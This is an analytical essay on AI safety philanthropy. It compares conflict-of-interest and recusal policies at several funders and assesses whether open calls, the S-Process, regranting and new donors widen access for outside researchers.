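### The rules compared

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* contains the current rules of the largest funder. For the LTFF, the most detailed public document is Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020), a draft he published as one of the fund's managers. EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, later gave its managers a provisional policy that differed from the draft in important ways. Mowshowitz described the procedure in SFF's 2021 round.

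| | Ties that count | Who learns of them | Who must withdraw | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Family, partners, close friends, financial supporters, past employers, mentors and mentees | The legal team, the investigator's manager and other approvers | Depends on the case; no tie leads automatically to recusal | Generally no personal ties since August 2017 |
| LTFF draft, 2020 | Family, partners, some former partners, housemates, close friends, major collaborators | The other fund managers | Close family, and partners from the past year | Several of the lesser ties, if the fund makes the grant |
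| EA Funds' later policy | Anything that could seriously bias judgement or seem to, including close friendship | The fund's chair | By default, anyone with such a tie | Nothing, unless the managers choose to disclose it |
| SFF, 2021 | Conflicts that evaluators declare and the group votes on | The other evaluators | Anyone with a conflict, though they may answer questions | The recommended grants |

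At Coefficient Giving, investigators update their list of relationships at least once a year. For each conflict, the legal team may then recommend only telling the other approvers, having an independent reviewer assess the grant, or having the investigator withdraw. The choice depends partly on how close the relationship is and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Considering availability is sensible, but it makes the rule weakest in new specialties, where only one or two people understand the work and they probably know each other.

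The earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, is very similar. Its examples of conflicts include an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner. The main addition in the newer version is a section that discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially grantees' boards, and suggests they become board observers or just give detailed feedback instead.

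Open Philanthropy disclosed personal relationships in its published explanations of grants until August 2017, when it stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It thought some of them had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. The people approving a grant still learn about these relationships and can discount an investigator's enthusiasm, but outsiders can no longer do the same.

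### The argument over recusal

Habryka's draft set unusually specific thresholds. A past relationship was relevant if it had lasted more than two weeks or involved more than three dates. Friends counted as close if they spent at least about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. A joint project counted if it took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake. But only close family ties and current or recent romantic relationships were enough for recusal.

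Several readers thought this was too lax. One said a close friendship or active collaboration should obviously require recusal. Another doubted that anyone could vote objectively on funding a housemate or someone they had loved two years earlier, especially if the applicant was desperate for the money.

Habryka replied that only one or two of the fund's managers usually knew enough to assess a given project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. None of the managers worked full-time, and they couldn't spend more than an hour together on each grant. In his experience, when the best-informed person withdrew, nobody else argued for the grant and it was much less likely to happen. Recusal would therefore punish applicants for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know promising projects.

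A commenter proposed a compromise in which the conflicted manager would tell the other managers what they knew but wouldn't vote. Habryka worried that the others would trust their colleague, so their votes would only appear independent. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from this risk, arguing that other managers should research the application themselves because the policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still effectively decides.

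This example uses invented numbers to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 100 friends of one manager apply, and half have strong projects. Each weak project the fund supports wastes $60,000. The last two columns give the fund's total gain, depending on how much a strong project is worth after subtracting the grant.

| Who decides | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Gain if a strong project is worth $100,000 | Gain if it is worth $20,000 |
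|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend | 40 | 20 | $2.8 million | −$0.4 million |
| Colleagues who know little about the applicants | 20 | 10 | $1.4 million | −$0.2 million |
| Colleagues who have questioned the friend | 35 | 10 | $2.9 million | $0.1 million |

If recusal means losing the friend's knowledge, the friend should decide whenever a strong project is worth more than $30,000. Someone who believes in hits-based giving will think the best projects are worth far more than that, and will therefore tolerate a lot of favouritism. The compromise does best in both columns, but only if colleagues can use the friend's knowledge without adopting the friend's bias. Habryka doubted that a part-time committee could do this. If its members just deferred to the friend, the results would match the first row.

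Habryka also expected that if managers had to recuse themselves over friendships, very often only one person would be left to vote. If each of five managers had a 40 percent chance of being close to an applicant, independently of the others, about 9 percent of applications would have at most one eligible voter. If the chance were 70 percent, the share would be 53 percent. His fear is therefore realistic only in a very close-knit field, or for applicants whom everyone knows.

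One commenter defended personal judgement by pointing out that chief executives regularly make sensible decisions about close colleagues, including whether to fire them, without recusing themselves. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a company that keeps incompetent friends in important jobs will tend to lose money, whereas a fund may never find out that a friend's research was useless. Another participant noted that an organisation that isn't accountable to markets may need extra oversight.

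### What disclosure costs

Habryka preferred disclosure to recusal because donors could see the ties and say if they thought the resulting grants were bad. One donor-minded critic thought disclosure mattered more for the LTFF than for Open Philanthropy, because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few very rich people who could ask about anything, while the LTFF's many donors had only its published information to go on. The critic trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because it no longer disclosed conflicts.

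But the most useful disclosures are often the most private. Several readers objected to publishing anyone's past relationships. Applicants might stay away, or might agree because they needed the money and regret it later. Habryka answered that more than half of the concrete abuses of power he had seen, in effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships that vaguely worded policies had failed to address. This is a reason to require managers to report such relationships to someone, though not necessarily to the public.

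One commenter suggested following the Australian Public Service, where officials report possible conflicts to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a confidential record. Others wanted an external board. Habryka feared that a board whose members had little time and no stake in the result would slow the fund down and divide responsibility among too many people. Another proposal would let applicants ask for a particular manager to be recused, since the fund would not publish the ties behind past recusals.

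Public disclosure also leaves out rejected applicants, the people favouritism would hurt. Habryka planned no conflict statements for them because the fund didn't reveal who had applied. He admitted that this left many decisions without accountability. Donors might learn that a successful applicant was a manager's housemate, but not that the manager had turned down a better proposal from a stranger or a former partner.

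EA Funds' later policy nearly reversed the draft. It gave critics the stricter recusal they wanted. By default, a manager who was close friends with an applicant would withdraw from both the discussion and the vote, and would lose access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. The manager could still give information as an ordinary referee would. But managers didn't have to tell even the chair what kind of relationship it was, and the fund didn't have to publish anything, so donors lost the disclosure that Habryka had offered in place of stricter recusal.

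The policy also had an exception for the problem he had raised. If an applicant lived with the only person who understood the research, the fund would first look for another good grantmaker. If it couldn't find one, the chair and the executive director would discuss the case carefully and might let the conflicted person evaluate the application. The rationale was that a biased evaluation was better than none or one that was significantly worse.

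### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant began a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy had disclosed another connection in its account of an earlier grant, naming Dario Amodei as one of its scientific advisers. Amodei was working at OpenAI by the time of the 2017 grant. An adviser who works at a laboratory can help a funder judge it, but he also has an interest in its getting money.

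The two ties raise different problems. Amodei's existed before the grant, so the usual remedies apply, such as telling the approvers, discounting his opinion, and asking someone else. Karnofsky's seat on the board came with the grant. A board member owes loyalty to the organisation, while the head of a funder has to be willing to refuse it more money. Disclosure doesn't resolve that conflict, since everyone involved already knew about the seat.

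In 2016 every grant recommendation needed approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. If the same rule applied, recusal would also have been awkward, because it would have left Tuna as the only approver. Coefficient Giving now has a general presumption against staff taking such a seat, though its policy allows board service under certain conditions.

Karnofsky's seat may also have been a large part of what the funder was paying for. If a board member could make an important laboratory safer, that influence might have been worth more than the funder's independence. Open Philanthropy would then have deliberately accepted a conflict of interest in exchange for a vote, which a board observer would not have had. We can't judge whether that was a good bet in 2017 from the ties or from OpenAI's later history.

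Readers also can't tell from the published explanation how much the ties affected the decision. Someone other than the grant investigator wrote it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Karnofsky had explained in 2016 that Open Philanthropy separated its public accounts from its decisions so that staff wouldn't avoid good grants that were hard to justify in writing. This separation may improve decisions, but it makes the public account weaker evidence of why the funder made them.

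### When Mowshowitz had to withdraw

One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get an applicant funded by SFF, because the evaluators don't take a majority vote and funding depends more on who wants to support the applicant most. Mowshowitz thought an evaluator's recusal therefore mattered less than people might expect, because others could and often did make up the difference. But he also said his own recusal had cost one applicant money.

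In a simplified version of the process, an applicant gets the largest amount any evaluator would give. If Mowshowitz would have given $200,000 and the next highest evaluator $150,000, his recusal costs the applicant $50,000. It costs nothing if another evaluator would have given $250,000. The cost is highest when the conflicted evaluator sees promise in the applicant that nobody else does, which is also the case hits-based giving is meant to protect.

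Favouritism would also do the most damage in this case. Mowshowitz may have valued the applicant more highly because he understood the work or because of the tie, and he is poorly placed to tell which. If it was the tie, the rule was meant to cause the loss. Comparing the applicant's later results with those of similar grantees might help, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant.

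We should also expect to hear more about the drawbacks of recusal than its benefits, because an evaluator who withdraws knows which applicant lost funding and roughly how much. Strangers who lose funding because an evaluator favoured a friend never find out.

Outsiders can check little of this. Twelve people recommended grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, but only six agreed to be named publicly, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Anonymity may protect evaluators from lobbying and resentment, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing an applicant's undeclared friendship with one of the other six.

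### Shared views without a conflict

All of these rules cover relationships between a particular evaluator and a particular applicant. Evaluators can still favour an applicant they have never met because she shares their assumptions, and they would have nothing to declare. Mowshowitz's fellow evaluators, for instance, took comfort in EA branding, and this was not a conflict of interest under any of the policies.

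Recusal does little to correct an imbalance of opinion on a panel. If four of six evaluators belong to school A and one of them withdraws because she knows an applicant, A's share falls only from 67 to 60 percent. If an evaluator from school B withdraws instead, A's share rises to 80 percent. The Swedish fellowship studies also suggest that the remaining evaluators still feel goodwill towards a colleague's friend after the colleague withdraws.

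Habryka's draft went a little further than the other rules by advising managers to consider disclosing a history of conflict with an applicant, or with a group the applicant seemed to belong to. It also advised them to consider whether the applicant's organisation competed with their own. Following this advice could expose hostility towards a rival school of thought. But the advice wasn't binding, and managers had no similar reason to disclose that they agreed with an applicant about nearly everything.

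A funder couldn't treat agreement as a conflict of interest, because anyone who knows enough to judge a proposal will have opinions about the subject. Karnofsky's safeguard of seeking out the best counter-arguments addresses the problem more directly, although the staff who share a view also choose which counter-arguments are worth hearing. SFF has instead varied the evaluators. Its 2024 round had Fairness and Freedom tracks alongside the main one, with different people making recommendations in each, though they all advised the same funder, Jaan Tallinn.

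## Have open calls, regranting and new funders let outsiders in?

Recusal and disclosure matter only after an application reaches someone who will read it. AI safety funders have tried to change whose applications get read by inviting strangers to apply, giving several evaluators separate budgets, and looking for more donors.

### Coefficient Giving's open calls

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million on them, about a ninth of the $351 million it committed to AI safety that year. Ana could have read what the largest funder wanted before she knew anyone who worked there, so the call addressed the complaint about access. The call did less to counter entrenched ideas, because the funder chose the areas and could not have included an approach its staff had never heard of.

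Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a separate call for work on AI governance, suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on a first form and aimed for a reply within three weeks. Those who passed then needed two to six hours to write a full proposal. A successful applicant could therefore finish the writing in about a day, compared with the 38 working days that Australian medical researchers spent on a proposal.

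Coefficient Giving also expected many strong applicants to "hold views that differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff. But it said familiarity with the staff's general outlook would probably help, and it wanted only work with major relevance to catastrophic risks. So someone who thought the staff favoured the wrong policies had some hope of being funded, but someone who thought AI's present-day harms mattered more did not.

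Some of the terms would have worked against a newcomer. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects try other funders first. Ana's $60,000 for six months, or $120,000 a year, is below that range. Coefficient Giving also preferred research leaders with a track record, working with an established institution. An applicant without a track record could strengthen a proposal by naming expert advisers, which is easier for someone who already knows some experts.

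Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely, but it closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The change mostly affects outsiders, because even while the call was open, Coefficient Giving told past grantees to contact their grant investigator directly, and they presumably still can.

This could be a good use of staff time and still make the field harder to enter. Suppose a team can either fund ten projects through an open call, four of them run by people it had never heard of, or start twelve projects itself, one of them run by a stranger. The second option produces two more projects but funds three fewer strangers. Staff could avoid that loss by searching for founders in neighbouring fields. In Malawi, men who were told to refer a woman nearly always found one. But staff have to decide to look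 outside their own circle, whereas outsiders can respond to a call without being sought out.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people applied to either call, how many it funded, or how many of those were new to it. The share of first-time grantees would be useful, but it could overstate how many outsiders were funded, because it would include people like a MATS graduate whose mentor talks to grantmakers every week. A better measure would be the share of grantees who, before applying, were not known to any grantmaker or to anyone a grantmaker consulted.

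Coefficient Giving still runs open calls. In spring 2026 its biosecurity team asked for expressions of interest of up to 500 words, according to *Open Thread 428* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to found technical AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Outsiders who plan to build a large organisation can therefore apply, but those who want to spend six months testing an idea still have to look elsewhere for funding.

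The public database grantmaking.ai lists AI safety projects seeking money. In July 2026 it offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Anyone in the community can post a review of a project, and donors can read it. Ana could finally see what people say about her and reply. But this openness makes candid reviewing harder, because a researcher who thinks a friend's project is weak now has to say so where the friend can read it.

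### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Open calls change who can apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has concentrated on a different problem, how to keep a committee from funding only what all its members like. Its method, the S-Process, works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, draws a curve for every applicant they want to support. The curve shows how much good the recommender thinks the next dollar would do, and it normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
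2. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. Software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar they value most.
4. That $1,000 moves the applicant further along everyone's curve, so other recommenders may now prefer to give elsewhere.
5. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their curves and run the simulation again.

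In this invented example, three recommenders can each direct $100,000, and each of four applicants can use exactly $100,000. The numbers are each recommender's estimates of how much good a dollar would do.

| Applicant | Recommender P | Recommender Q | Recommender R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

P spends all 100 turns on A, Q on B, and R on C. A committee that ranked applicants by average score would have funded B, C and D, but not A. The S-Process can therefore support an unpopular idea if one recommender believes in it. It also gives critics some protection, because a recommender who resents a critic can withhold only their own share of the money, unless they persuade the others.

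SFF has added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which has the opposite effect. It is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the evaluators' curves. In the 2025 round, SFF allocated about a tenth of the money according to these averaged curves.

### Did separate tracks widen the choice?

In 2024, SFF created a Freedom track to support work against concentrations of power and a Fairness track to support uses of AI that help people with little power. Each has three recommenders, compared with six in the main track, and all 12 recommenders can recommend any eligible application.

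In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the $10–20 million it had expected.

| Who recommended the money | Amount | What SFF had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $14.97 million | $6–12 million |
| Freedom track | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness track | $1.8 million | $2–4 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | No estimate |

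The extra recommenders affected who got money. Of the 88 recommended grants on SFF's list, 28 included no money from the main track. One of these was $170,000 for Cornell University's Responsible AI Lab, led by Angelina Wang. All of it came from the Fairness track, and the lab might have received nothing without that track.

But the main track's recommenders did not necessarily dislike the projects they gave nothing. The Centre for the Governance of AI also got nothing from them, yet it received $431,000 from the simulated average, and they made up half of that average. They may have valued it but seen that others were already funding it.

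Much of the Freedom track's money also went to people the field already knew well. The track supplied $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Two of the main track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and presumably had to recuse themselves, so the Freedom track may have made up for their recusal. Applications that asked to be considered only for the Freedom track received just $1.11 million in total.

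AI is Tallinn's main priority, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the round at 86 percent, or about $29 million. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2–4 million. SFF says these are meant for projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds. The new rounds widen the range of causes, but a dissenting AI safety researcher would still apply to the main round.

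### Why more judges can add little variety

When one enthusiast is enough to fund a project, the judges need to be enthusiastic about different things. Suppose each of six recommenders has a 20 percent chance of seeing the promise in an unusual proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one sees it is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 percent

If the judges all learned the field from the same people and always react alike, the chance stays at 20 percent. If they react alike half the time and independently the other half, it is 47 percent. Doubling the number of judges raises the chance to 93 percent when they react independently, but leaves it at 20 percent when they always react alike.

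The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changes its recommenders more in some tracks than in others. None of the three main-track recommenders it named in 2024 was named again in 2025, but all three people it named in the special tracks (Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman) served again that year. Scott Alexander, who judged in 2024, returned in 2026, and Mowshowitz has now taken part four times. Experienced judges save time because they know the applicants and the procedure, but the tracks that SFF created to bring in other values seem to have relied most on returning judges.

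Even different judges can behave alike when they are short of time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after a first filter, and that SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application, if none of the time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he called heavy reliance on rules of thumb inevitable. Favoring familiar names is one of the easiest rules to apply in nine minutes, so a fund that accepts more applications without adding time to read them may help the people its judges already know.

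### Getting past the speculators

Speculation grants narrowed the applications to 200. A speculation grant is a small advance that guarantees an application a place in the round. About 40 speculators make these grants from their own budgets, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Recommenders can add an application that no speculator supported, but they rarely do.

Speculators share some of the strengths of the recommenders' process. Only one of the 40 has to like a project, and their grants can differ from what the recommenders later decide. In 2025, for example, they gave the Center for AI Safety about $434,000, while the final recommendation was $289,000. Across the round, payments above the final recommendations totaled $590,000.

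Speculators' incentives are less favourable to unusual ideas. According to Terri Clark, a 2026 applicant, SFF replenishes speculators' budgets after a round, and the budgets grow or shrink depending on how the grants turn out. If "turning out well" means that the recommenders later approve of the grant, speculators have a reason to predict what the recommenders will like. Their bonus would then depend on the taste of 12 other people, whereas the bonus in the Kolkata experiment rewarded people for finding someone who could solve puzzles, which have correct answers.

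In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Clark describes seeking funding as an outsider. She runs a small AI company in a Michigan town, had no contacts in effective altruism, and learned of SFF from an online newsletter. SFF requires a company to be incorporated and have a bank account, so she founded one to apply, and an online bank turned the company away. She also filled in the wrong one of two long templates. An individual researcher like Ana would have needed a charity to receive the money for her.

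Clark got help from Liron Shapira, a recommender in the main track. In Shapira (2026), *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, he had publicly urged people to apply and offered to check whether their descriptions were clear. He told Clark that hers was too abstract, and she rewrote it before the deadline. Such help improves access, but it depends on one recommender's generosity and on an applicant happening to read his newsletter.

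SFF's approval rate for speculation grant requests, which Clark understood to be over 95 percent, covers only the applications SFF went on to evaluate. Clark concluded from this rate that the main obstacle is finding out that SFF exists, but SFF could report the same rate if 1,000 people applied and speculators supported only 200. Publishing the number of applications received before speculators chose which to support would show whether strangers mostly fail to apply or mostly fail to find a speculator.

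### Who funds whom at Manifund

Regranting removes the committee. A Manifund regrantor can fund a project without asking the other regrantors, and usually posts the reasons publicly. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors since the programme began. In the budget year from spring 2025 to summer 2026, they made 146 grants averaging about $14,000, including some of only a few hundred dollars for conference travel. Few larger funders would make grants this small, but they can matter a great deal to a newcomer.

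The largest amounts went to better-known people. The table compares the six projects that received most in that year with SFF's recommendations for 2025.

| Project | From Manifund's regrantors | Number of regrantors | From SFF in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | $103,000 |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | None listed |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | $1.31 million |
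| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | None listed |
| A film about AI gradually disempowering people | $100,000 | 2 | None listed |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | $170,000, to its parent organisation |

Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, received 18 percent of the year's money. Its largest backer, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, had asked it to apply. At least a third of the year's money went to organisations that SFF also supported in 2025. The two groups of evaluators may belong to the same social circle, or may just both recognise good work. Either way, the overlap limits how much regranting widens the range of projects that get money.

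Regrantors' published reasons also show how much they rely on referrals. Lyptus is a new research group in Sydney, far from the field's main centres. Joel Becker, who gave the group its entire $150,000, wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Thomas Larsen supported another project after several people he trusted gave it "universally positive" references. Referrals can therefore reach people far from the main centres, but only if a regrantor's colleagues know them.

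Regranting seems most useful to insiders whom the largest funder won't support. One regrantor who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation run by Oliver Habryka, said Lightcone had a harder time than most raising money from the usual sources. Another said several groups like Apart also struggled to get institutional funding. When one funder can't end a project by refusing to fund it, the project's staff can criticise that funder more safely, though so far this has mostly helped people with a reputation.

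### More donors with the same advisers

Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that other donors would strengthen the coalition behind the field, increase total funding, which was still too small, and support work that Good Ventures was poorly placed to fund. It estimated that its recommendations to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving was assessing its own recommendations, but if the estimate is even roughly right, some good applicants were missing out because of who the main donor was, not because of their plans.

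Coefficient Giving offered to prepare a portfolio of recommended grants for each new donor. By the time of the governance call, more than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about its recommendations. If Good Ventures supplied half of a field's money and half of the other donors' money followed Coefficient Giving's advice, Coefficient Giving's staff would still guide 75 percent of the total.

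New donors can make a difference even when they take advice from the same staff as existing donors. For instance, Good Ventures won't fund some right-of-centre policy work, but a donor without that restriction can. This doesn't help applicants whom the staff find unconvincing.

Newer foundations have also hired from older ones. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation hired a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker to work on its strategy. That autumn, Astralis and a funder called Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) promised a first reply within four weeks to an application that should take less than an hour. Such calls give newcomers another chance at funding. But grantmakers are so scarce that a new foundation looking for an experienced one has few places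 to hire from outside the existing funders.

The Long-Term Future Fund had made independence one of its main arguments for support. In late 2024 one of its managers wrote that AI companies paid for a large share of technical safety research, which could discourage people who hoped to work there from criticising them. The manager added that other large funders often had investments in the companies or social ties to their leaders. The manager thought the fund should offer independent researchers an alternative, but admitted it was far too small to counterbalance the companies. A budget of $1 million would pay about ten people for a year.

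The fund was more independent of the companies than of its own circle. Some of its money had come from Tallinn, whom Shapira describes as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and its part-time managers often worked in the field they funded. The manager also warned that proposed replacements for the LTFF tended to shut down early or do less than they promised. The LTFF has now closed, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will show whether that pattern continues.

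### Money from AI companies and their staff

The largest new sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that $40 billion a year depended on the stock market listings of two companies. That is about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, but the estimate could be far too high, like any forecast based on share prices. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026.

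Whether this money reaches outsiders depends on whom the new donors ask for advice. Mowshowitz expects the donors to be busy and expert in other subjects. He thinks that without help they will choose safe and obvious organisations, or hand the money to cautious regranting bodies that all make the same mistakes.

Anton Leicht's *The Flood* makes a similar prediction about US politics. He sees only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which share a narrow view of tactics and have strong reasons to guard their position. He expects donors who arrive in a hurry to either give these groups more than they can use well or give nothing. He proposes building a wider range of organisations before the money comes. He doesn't show that the existing groups have kept rivals out, but they would not need to, because donors will fund the few organisations they can find.

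Lightcone Commons was built for these donors. It applies the S-Process to several funders at once, and anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Funders can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money, follow whichever evaluators they like, and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders let them direct.

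Several of Lightcone Commons' rules should help strangers. Its *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, applicants can be individuals, companies or charities in almost any country, and nobody needs a speculation grant first. But it solves the nine-minute problem by letting evaluators ignore subjects outside their interests, so an unfamiliar proposal could in principle go unread by all of them. SFF requires every recommender to at least skim each application that has a speculation grant.

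The platform's choice of evaluators matters even more. Lightcone Commons says in *The commons without the tragedy* that it draws on its own "strong network of evaluators" and that funders can bring theirs. If the new donors bring people from medicine, government or business, the platform could widen the field's judgement a good deal. If they rely on the existing evaluators, they will mostly get advice from people who have judged for SFF and the LTFF. The 2 percent fee gives evaluators some reason to recommend what donors already find plausible. The platform could publish how much of each round's money followed the recommendations of evaluators brought in by new funders.

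### Funders outside the circle

Governments and foundations outside effective altruism are more likely to bring different judges. AISI sought people new to the subject in its call for alignment research, and its budget does not depend on any of the field's donors. Mozilla's foundation received over 1,000 applications from 114 countries for a programme with ten places, according to Clark, whom it rejected. At most 1 percent of applications could succeed, so the open call did not make entry likely. In its rejection email, the foundation told applicants how many people had applied and what the best applications had in common. Clark used this advice in her application to SFF, and a fund that can't give individual feedback could easily send a similar email.

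AI companies also offer help directly. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab promised up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to researchers studying the safety of openly available models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A newcomer with a job or a university place could use the credits to run experiments that would otherwise be too expensive, but Ana could not pay her rent with them. Researchers who rely on a company's tools also have a reason to be careful what they say about it.

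Having many donors protects researchers less if the donors' wealth depends on the same companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. Employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation would lose much of their wealth in such a crash, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. A researcher with grants from four of these donors might therefore lose them all at once, regardless of what the donors thought of her work.
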